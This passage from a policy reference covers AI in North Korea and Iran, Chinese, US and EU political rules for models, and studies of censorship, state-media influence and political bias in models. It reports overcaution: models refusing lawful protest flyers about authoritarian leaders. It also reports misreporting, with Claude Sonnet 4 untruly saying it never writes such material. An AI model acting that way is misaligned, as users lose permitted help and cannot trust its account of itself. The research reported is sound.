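The notice would be unnecessary if the model could discuss only science, so North Korea seems to have left the foreign model's political content mostly unchanged and to rely on the filter and fear of punishment. This is much cheaper than retraining the model to hold the state's views, but it is practical only where the government can watch nearly everyone who uses the system, as North Korea's can. *Digital Architecture of Control* (Baek, 2025) reports that nobody in the country has free access to the internet and that about a fifth of the population uses the national network's Wi-Fi service. North Korean phones can take automatic screenshots and mark files so that officials can trace who shared them, according to *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025).

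A small elite seems to have more access. In early 2025 a state video showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University studying ChatGPT, and one spoke of finding "ways to make it our own", according to Asia News Network's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*. The researchers may have worked only from teaching material rather than ChatGPT itself. Park Min-ju, a South Korean specialist quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, thinks it highly likely that the state lets trainee hackers and other technical staff use ChatGPT under supervision.

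### Weapons and income

North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones. Kim said drones and AI should be a top priority in modernising the armed forces (Nover, 2025, *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones*). In October 2026 the country demonstrated drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles that it said used small AI models.

No outside expert has examined these weapons. Film of a drone hitting a target does not show whether AI, a person or a fixed route guided it. The claim that the weapons use AI is believable for simple functions, since North Korean scientists have published work on tracking objects with old chips, but much less believable for anything that needs a large model on board.

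A 2022 study gives a better idea of what North Korea's armed forces may want. Two North Korean researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train a simulated fighter. The program scored higher for winning, hitting the enemy with a larger share of its artillery shells, and surviving longer. The paper describes the simulation as a battle game, and 38 North considers the work to be at a very early stage, but a commander could use a better version to compare tactics before a real fight.

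North Korea already uses AI to earn money. Thousands of its computer workers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names, using AI to apply, disguise who they are and do the work. Most just send their wages home, but some steal technology from their employers, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*. Some target AI companies, where they earn wages while learning skills the state wants.

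North Korean hackers also use foreign AI models to prepare attacks and thefts. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that one group had set up language models on its own machines (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says*, 2026). AI companies cannot cut off access to downloaded models by closing a hacker's account.

The Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group, warns that North Korea is also building AI to monitor its 26 million people. A North Korean company advertises security cameras that use AI, and much of the country's published AI research would suit surveillance. How widely the police use AI is unknown. They already have informers, travel permits and a closed computer network, so they need AI less than most police forces do.

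### Why both adapt other countries' models

The amount of computation needed to train a frontier model leaves both countries little choice. The frontier training run described at the start of this reference needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take a thousand P100 chips more than 470 years at 40% of their peak speed.

Adapting a small model is easy by comparison. Suppose a North Korean team wants to train a downloaded model with seven billion parameters on 100 million tokens of Korean scientific text. The cost is

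6 × 7 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which a single P100 could do in about six days. In practice the team would need several cards or a method that changes only part of the model, because a P100 has just 16 gigabytes of memory. That is still within reach of a university laboratory. Running the finished model takes less, since at four bits per parameter it fits into 3.5 gigabytes.

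Sanctions do little to keep open-weight models out of Iran and North Korea, because they work best on physical goods. American companies don't offer ChatGPT or Claude in either country, but anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model and carry it across a border on a memory stick. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek is already unusually popular in Iran. The Korea Times (2025) reported that a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan praised China for matching ChatGPT cheaply and without advanced chips. The newspaper was wrong about the chips, since DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia hardware, but the story would appeal to North Korea because sanctions bar it from importing such chips.

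Like other users of open models, both countries would slowly fall further behind if Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest work.

In *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Sang-bae Kim, a political scientist at Seoul National University, argues that limited AI can still do great damage when a state combines it with weapons and hackers it already has. Kim fears that this undermines South Korea's hope of deterring the North with better technology. The argument is convincing for cybercrime, where North Korea has already stolen huge sums, but for missiles and drones it relies mostly on Pyongyang's own claims.

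### What Russia and China could change

Russia can offer Iran and North Korea experience of war. North Korea sent troops to fight against Ukraine and received air-defence and electronic-warfare equipment from Russia. A treaty the two countries signed in June 2024 lists AI as a field for cooperation. The head of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said in July 2025 that North Korea was sending students and researchers to Russia, according to KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia trong lĩnh vực trí tuệ*. Russia reportedly gave Iran tactical advice and parts for improved Shahed drones during the 2026 war. Some of those drones may have carried AI, but this is unconfirmed.

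Russian help could improve Iran's and North Korea's drones within a year or two, because a targeting system needs only a small chip and a tested design. It would do almost nothing for their language models, because Russia is itself short of the advanced chips those models need.

If China sent 1% of Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips to Iran or North Korea, the recipient would have the equivalent of nearly 9,000 Nvidia H100s, almost as much computing power as Mistral used to train Large 4. With those chips and a capable team, Iran could plausibly train a respectable model. North Korea would find it harder because its power supply is weak and its researchers are isolated.

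There is no public sign that Beijing plans to send either country a large shipment of AI chips. Its own companies cannot get enough chips, and such a shipment would risk new American sanctions. So far China has helped in more limited ways, such as supplying surveillance equipment to Iran and doing joint research with North Korean universities. A Chinese company's AI-labelled satellite images may also have helped Iran find American bases in the Gulf, according to an Australian news report cited by Recorded Future. China could also let either country rent computing power in Chinese data centres, which would be harder for outsiders to detect than a shipment and easier for Beijing to withdraw.

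## The political values governments require of AI models

China tells every company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public which political content to avoid. The United States sets political requirements only for the language models that federal agencies buy. The European Union prescribes no political viewpoint, but it bans certain uses of AI and requires companies to protect people's rights. These rules only partly explain how models behave. In recent tests, several American models gave answers that suited authoritarian governments, although no law required it.

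### Three sets of rules

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Interim Measures, 2023 | Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | AI Act, 2024 |
| Who is bound | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Federal agencies and, through contracts, companies that sell them language models | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU |
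| Political requirement | Uphold core socialist values | Truthful and ideologically neutral answers | No official viewpoint, but respect for fundamental rights |
| Check before launch | Safety assessment and filing with the regulator | None for public services | Risk assessment for the most powerful models |
| Result of a breach | Orders to correct or suspend the service, other legal penalties, possibly prosecution | Loss of the contract, plus the cost of removing the model | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses |

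The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to uphold the twelve core socialist values, which include patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. In practice, this list matters less than the prohibitions that accompany it. A service may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article also bans obscenity and ethnic hatred and tells developers to prevent discrimination, so parts of it resemble European rules. But the ban on harming the nation's image can cover accurate criticism.

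A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

The Measures don't apply to research, internal company use or services offered only outside mainland China, so Moonshot could in principle give foreigners a model with no political limits. Tests of Chinese models outside China suggest that developers usually don't do this, probably because maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two.

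### How a Chinese model is tested and registered

The pass marks are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect in November 2025, and Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it. The standard lists 31 risks, eight of which concern core socialist values. The others include discrimination, copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

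Before training, developers have to sample each source of data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They then filter the remaining data with keywords, automatic classifiers and human spot checks. A related draft standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, covers training data in more detail and classifies criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem. During later training, developers can use examples that human reviewers have checked for safety.

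The finished model then faces three tests.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Are its answers free of the 31 risks? | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| Does it refuse questions it should refuse? | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

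The bank for the first test must include at least 50 questions on each of the eight political risks, or 400 of the 2,000. The sample is large enough that a model that gave acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90%. The choice of questions matters more than the sample size. The banks are not public, and companies probably write at least some of the questions themselves.

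The third test requires a model to answer nearly all of a set of questions that must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs". This stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything political. The easiest way to pass all three tests may be to train a model to recite the official position.

The two refusal marks appear in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard in such a competitive industry. But companies need approval before they can launch, so they have good reason to follow even the optional parts.

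To get that approval, a company files its generative AI service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and its algorithm with the CAC's central office. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this "dual filing". The process usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. An app that uses an already approved model needs only a local registration.

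By the end of February 2026, companies had filed 796 services and registered 481 apps (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, 2026). Another 72 services and 49 apps followed in March and April (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026). So the system lets many products through, but each company knows that the regulator can withdraw its permission.

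After launch, the standard requires companies to monitor what users type and to act against those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, for example by suspending their access. It recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week. In a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC made several companies tighten their controls. It reported that Baichuan, a Beijing developer, had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had improved its blocking of politically sensitive content.

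### American terms for federal buyers

President Trump set out the American requirements on 23 July 2025 in his order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He accepted that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but argued that it should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of his examples was a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

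The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means a developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House budget office (OMB) turned these principles into instructions for agencies in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to include the principles in every new contract for a language model. The rule covers civilian and military departments but exempts national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow it. It also exempts models that agencies download under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still check them. The memo expires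 after two years unless OMB extends it.

Sellers must provide their acceptable use rules, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the results of political bias tests, the hidden instructions given to the model, and any changes the company made to comply with another government's rules, such as China's or the EU's. But OMB sets no test questions or passing score, so officials have a lot of discretion over what counts as neutral.

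If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The seller must then pay the cost of taking the model out of use, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has proposed tougher wording. Its March 2026 draft named DEI as an "ideological dogma" and would have let the government suspend a system until the seller fixed it, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Companies objected, but the revised draft that GSA published in June made the neutrality requirement stricter. It requires contractors to ensure that a model is unbiased, while the March draft asked them to make commercial efforts to do so, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause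 Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

A government that calls one set of ideas dogma is itself making a political judgement. The order could also affect the public, because a company that sells one model to everyone may adjust it to please its federal customers. Still, a developer that rejects the order's terms loses only government business, while a Chinese developer that rejects Beijing's terms cannot legally offer its model to the Chinese public. An American law that imposed political content on all chatbots would also face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

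### European rights and bans

The EU AI Act aims to protect health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, equality and free expression. Since February 2025 it has banned a short list of uses:

- manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment
- building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
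- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person.

Several of these bans restrict the state itself, whereas China's content rules restrict companies and users on the state's behalf. The European protection has a large gap because the Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

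The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce dangers to public safety and fundamental rights. The frontier training run described at the start of this reference would use 12 times that amount. The rules don't specify which opinions a model should express, though companies must obey other European laws on speech, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial.

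### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University tested the effect of Chinese censorship by comparing models from different countries. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, they asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally putting each question to each model in 100 separate conversations. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had removed from social media.

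| Model | Year of test | Share of Chinese-language questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | 2023 | 10% |
| Five models from outside China | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% |

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals. Some answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the essential facts completely, compared with about 8% for two other Chinese models, Baichuan and ChatGLM, and 6–10% for the foreign models. A false answer may be an ordinary mistake, so refusals are better evidence of censorship.

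In Pan and Xu's study, every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese models behaved differently only because they learned from censored Chinese text, they should be much more open in English. The gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank sharply on 30 less sensitive questions about China. If a general lack of skill or knowledge caused the gap, it would probably have shown up on those questions too.

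The tested version of ChatGLM, released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But one model is weak evidence, and its university origins may also explain the difference.

The study is observational, so it cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models also date from 2023. Pan and Xu accessed the models through programming interfaces, which do not include some of the censorship in consumer apps. Ernie Bot's app, for example, could end a conversation and erase it.

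### Newer models that recite the official line

A test from April 2026 covered more recent models and found a different kind of bias. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics from food to human rights. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far unnecessary material about China had displaced discussion of the country in question.

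When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with a sentence about Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The topic of the question triggered these diversions, whether or not the country was friendly to China. Questions about food, geography and education rarely triggered them.

The next table gives the share of answers scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics.

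| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

Language mattered much more here than in Pan and Xu's study, but the two tests measured different things. A model may refuse about as often in both languages and still recite slogans mainly in Chinese, the language in which they appear most often in its training data. GLM-5's big jump may also mean that Zhipu did most of its political training in Chinese, the language its regulator cares about most.

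Alibaba's Qwen is censored despite its low scores. On questions about Taiwan, which CEIAS counted separately, it gave politically distorted answers 97.5% of the time, more than any of the other models. Its answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the claim that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS asked each question only once per language and relied mostly on an AI model to score the answers. It also used OpenRouter, where hosting companies may add instructions. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but differences as large as those for Kimi and DeepSeek are unlikely to be due to chance.

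### How state media reach American models

Training data can give a model a government's views even if the government never orders the developer to include them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traced this process through six linked studies.

They began with CulturaX, a public web-text collection of the kind developers use to train models. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with news articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or that a party-linked study app had distributed. They counted two documents as a match if they shared many five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

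Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread across the wider web, so a developer could not remove them just by excluding official websites.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models' output. The researchers gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The American models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. This suggests that the models had seen the state material in training.

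The third study tested whether training on scripted news changes a model's answers. It used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. After extra training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

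This experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it probably overstates the effect. The scripted articles came at the end of training, in a language that was rare in the model's earlier training data. In a commercial model, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of other tokens.

The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into the same language, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose each answer about equally often. When an AI model did the judging, the figure ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users.

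People who write in Chinese may think better of China with or without state control. The last study partly addresses this objection with data from 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Where it was very free, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. This is only a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from others in many ways. But media control explains the pattern better than national pride, which free countries have too.

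The commercial models in these studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that they replicated three of the six studies, including the one on 37 countries, with the newest models available at publication.

Authoritarian governments may gain more from this process over time. State media usually publish for free, while newspapers in democracies increasingly charge readers, and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training. If these lawsuits succeed, state media could make up a larger share of the news that models learn from.

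### Refusing to criticise foreign rulers

American models can also favour authoritarian leaders when every question is in English. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026, tested ten models from six companies, including one model from Meta. Meta created the Board to review its content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through an independent trust.

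The Board asked each model to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) don't. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where such flyers are legal. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive states and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

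| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a protest flyer against President Trump all five times it was asked, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping. It sometimes said that it didn't produce such material about any political leader, which was untrue. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king of Thailand. As the Board warns, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of its cause.

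Grok and Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests, so a developer can build a model that treats all these governments alike. Google made both Gemini models, but only one treated the two groups of states differently. This suggests that the difference is a side effect of how Google trained each model rather than the result of a single company policy on foreign rulers.

Concern for users' safety is probably part of the reason. Models were generally more willing to write a poem than a protest flyer, which could put the person handing it out in danger. When models said people should not protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. That advice could be sensible for someone in Riyadh, but it makes little sense for someone planning a lawful protest in Brisbane.

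Taiwan is an exception to the general pattern because it protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, mainly because of Anthropic's models. Taiwanese law cannot explain this rate. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a dangerous subject, either from their training data or from training meant to keep them out of controversy.

The Board used only a few kinds of request and did not try to find out why models refused. It tested the models in March 2026, and the companies have since released newer ones.

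### Three ways in for a state's values

A state's values can therefore enter a model through commands to its developer, the text it learns from, or a company's caution. The studies help separate these causes because each varied something different. Pan and Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on the same questions in the same language, and their results point to commands. Waight and colleagues compared the same model in two languages, and their results point to training data. The Oversight Board changed only the country, keeping the model and language the same. Its results fit company caution best, although training data could also explain some of the refusals.

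The causes can also combine. Chinese developers train on text the state has already shaped, then add the political training the law requires. North Korea's chatbot, by contrast, seems to rely mainly on a filter around a foreign model.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Banning Chinese models would protect users from the effects of Beijing's commands to developers, but it would not remove state media from the training data of American models. Developers could reduce the influence of state media by checking their data in every language, and they could reduce models' excessive caution by testing whether a model treats similar requests about different governments alike.

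Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that neither the *Nature* paper nor the Oversight Board's report shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. Waight and colleagues think the influence has been unintentional so far. But now that governments know it works, they have a reason to publish more text for models to learn from.

### Whether political filtering makes models less capable

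Political filtering makes a model worse at answering political questions. A diplomat who asked Kimi for Australia's position and received China's would have learned nothing useful. Filtering can also affect answers on harmless subjects, as when DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

The effect on mathematics, science and programming appears much smaller. The best test would compare two versions of one model, trained with and without political filtering. The American search company Perplexity did something similar in February 2025, when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on topics that China censors. Perplexity reported that the new version reasoned about as well as the original. This result suggests the political training had done little damage to R1's reasoning that retraining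 could undo, but it can't show what R1 would have learned from text that DeepSeek left out of the training data.

Another study, which CEIAS summarises, compared DeepSeek's internal reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, but the model changed or omitted them in its answers. So at least some of the filtering hides knowledge without removing it, which would help explain why it has little effect on other skills.

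There is some evidence of wider harm. The American security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. According to CEIAS, the risk of severe flaws rose by up to half when the request mentioned a politically sensitive detail, such as the program's intended use in Tibet. If that increase applies to the 19%, the rate would reach about 28%. Political training may have taught the model to perform badly whenever such subjects appear, but the result doesn't prove that. It is also weak evidence about code written without political cues, which is most code.

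Any loss of general capability from filtering is probably modest, since Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026. Filtering might still set Chinese developers back a little, but the shortage of compute is a far better explanation for why they trail.

The rules also cause delays and cost money. A wait of two to five months is long in an industry where the leading countries are about half a year apart. But it delays a service's launch in China, not the model's training, and the company can release the model abroad in the meantime. ChinaTalk notes that the filing records don't count updates to existing models, so the delay probably falls mostly on new companies. An established developer such as Alibaba can spread the cost of reviewers, keyword lists and monthly updates to its test questions over hundreds of millions of users, while a start-up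 has to pay for them before it has any users.

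## Whether democracy or autocracy affects AI progress

Nobody has shown that democracy or autocracy in itself makes a country better at frontier AI. The best evidence comes from China, where police contracts and data helped companies that make face-recognition software. That result probably doesn't apply to language models, which need different data and many more chips.

Some people think autocracy helps AI progress because rulers can concentrate money, collect data on everyone and plan beyond the next election. Others think it hinders progress because rulers hear only what they want to hear and businesses fear a crackdown. There is also a case that a country's wealth, allies and supply chains matter far more than its political system.

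### Long plans and sudden changes

JPMorganChase says China had a head start in planning. China's 2017 strategy aimed to catch up with the leading AI countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025, as steps toward its 2030 goal. American policy changes more often. The Biden administration focused on denying technology to China, while the Trump administration has put more weight on selling American products.

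But rulers who can't be voted out can also change course abruptly, as China's did with its internet companies in 2020. A long-term plan also helps only if it backs the right technology, and China's planners wrote theirs in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The Chinese state can direct a great deal of money through its guidance funds, but private money paid for DeepSeek's breakthrough.

### How police demand helped Chinese AI companies

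The argument that surveillance helps AI has the most careful evidence. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China with almost three million government contracts and the software records of 7,837 face-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, local police purchases of face-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

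Unrest and police spending might both be higher in fast-growing cities, so the economists also used the weather to predict unrest. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can change whether people protest in a particular city, but it is unrelated to how modern the local police are. Unrest predicted this way led to an even larger increase in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

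They then used the weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that normally encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect where police had previously bought one standard deviation more AI, though the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This supports Anthropic's fear that AI will let rulers control a population with fewer helpers.

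The suppliers also benefited, producing about ten more software products within two years of their first police contract in a place with recent unrest than they otherwise would have. The average company had made 22 before its first contract. The increase included products for shops and other businesses, and it was larger than the increase for companies whose first contracts in such places came from other public bodies. The suppliers were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, in an industry where few companies export.

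A count of products doesn't measure their importance. Beraja and colleagues describe the products as mostly small inventions rather than breakthroughs. They also don't regard repression as the main source of Chinese innovation in AI.

Part of the benefit seems to come from data. To recognise faces reliably, a program needs video of many people from different angles, which police cameras record on a scale no company could match. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) compared police contracts in places with many high-resolution cameras and places with few. All the companies had police contracts, so money and connections were less likely to explain any difference. Contracts in places with many cameras led to about two more commercial products over three years than those in places with few. A company can use what it learned from police video to build a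 system for a shop, so work for the state didn't simply displace work for other customers.

### Why language models may be different

*AI-tocracy* cites an American government test of face recognition accuracy in which Chinese companies took the top four places. Despite this success, Chinese language models still trail American ones.

Police video is of little use in training a model that writes text or software, and police forces don't produce the expert examples its developers need. State data could matter more in medicine, where public hospitals hold records that companies cannot easily get elsewhere.

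Police orders are also a poor way to pay for a frontier model. A face-recognition company can sell the police exactly what they want, but a frontier developer needs a much bigger market. Zhipu, for example, has moved away from installing models for state customers. It also needs far more computing power than a face-recognition company, and more data or orders would not relieve its chip shortage.

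Language models can also produce text the government forbids, so their developers must meet content rules that hardly affect a camera system. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) weighs the harm that censorship does to research against the benefit of surveillance data. The balance looks worse for language models than for face recognition, because surveillance data help them less and censorship applies to them more directly.

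Police demand may have drawn engineers away from language models. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that it hurt other face-recognition companies, but they couldn't measure its effect on other kinds of AI. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman warned in *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, a 2021 version of the companion study, that a surveillance state's demand could distort innovation and crowd out other work.

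### How fear and bad information could hold autocracies back

Rulers who don't hold free elections have trouble finding out what people think. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that if these rulers turn to AI for help, it can reinforce their errors. For example, officials might train a program to detect discontent using police reports and social-media posts. If people are afraid to complain and local officials hide bad news, the program will underestimate discontent. Democracies also use biased programs, but people harmed by them can protest or sue, which makes the errors easier to find and correct.

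This theory is about how rulers govern, and it bears only indirectly on how well companies build models. The finding that face recognition reduces unrest seems to count against it, since the technology did what the police wanted. But *AI-tocracy* also cites research suggesting that reports of local protests help Beijing learn what local officials conceal. If cameras prevent those protests, Beijing may lose that information even as it gains control.

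*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model of how the problem can grow. In the model, repression makes a ruler safer for now but makes losing power later more dangerous. The ruler therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which makes a serious mistake more likely. In AI policy, such a mistake might be investing heavily in the wrong technology while nobody dares to object.

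Chinese companies have good reason to fear a crackdown. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities stopped Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, from selling about $34 billion of shares. Ma then disappeared from public view for months. Beraja and colleagues say he was detained. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it sold shares in New York, and banned tutoring companies from making a profit on school subjects.

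It is hard to tell how much the crackdown slowed Chinese AI. It eased in 2022, the year the United States restricted chip exports and OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any later weakness has several possible causes. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023, so the crackdown didn't deter every founder, and investors have returned. But nobody can count the companies that people decided not to start, or the founders who moved to Singapore or California.

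The danger may also vary by industry. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a ruler who needs AI for political control has a reason to respect AI makers' property. Consistent with this, the crackdown mostly affected payments, shopping, transport and tutoring rather than suppliers of police technology. Makers of language models may have less protection, because their products are less useful to the police and more likely to spread forbidden ideas.

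### Whether the two systems are converging

Since 2025 the American government has intervened in companies in ways that people more often associate with China. By October 2026 it had announced 43 deals for shares, or for rights to acquire them, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Fourteen were in chips, including the stake in Intel. The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) reports that President Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive weeks before that deal.

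Some arrangements give the US government influence over companies without ordinary shares. It holds a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto moving the headquarters or closing plants early, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration's investments in corporate stocks raise fears of 'crony capitalism'* (2026). Trump also demanded 15% of what Nvidia and AMD earned from selling certain AI chips to China. The government now takes 25% of H200 sales there through a tariff.

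The US government could take stakes in AI developers next. Trump said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, while Anthropic had held no such talks as of July.

Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes the US government's stakes in companies as attempts to gain control, unlike the temporary rescues of past financial crises. That description fits US Steel better than Intel, where the government has no seat on the board. The American programme is also still small, at $30 billion, or about 3% of what Chinese guidance funds invested in the decade to mid-2023.

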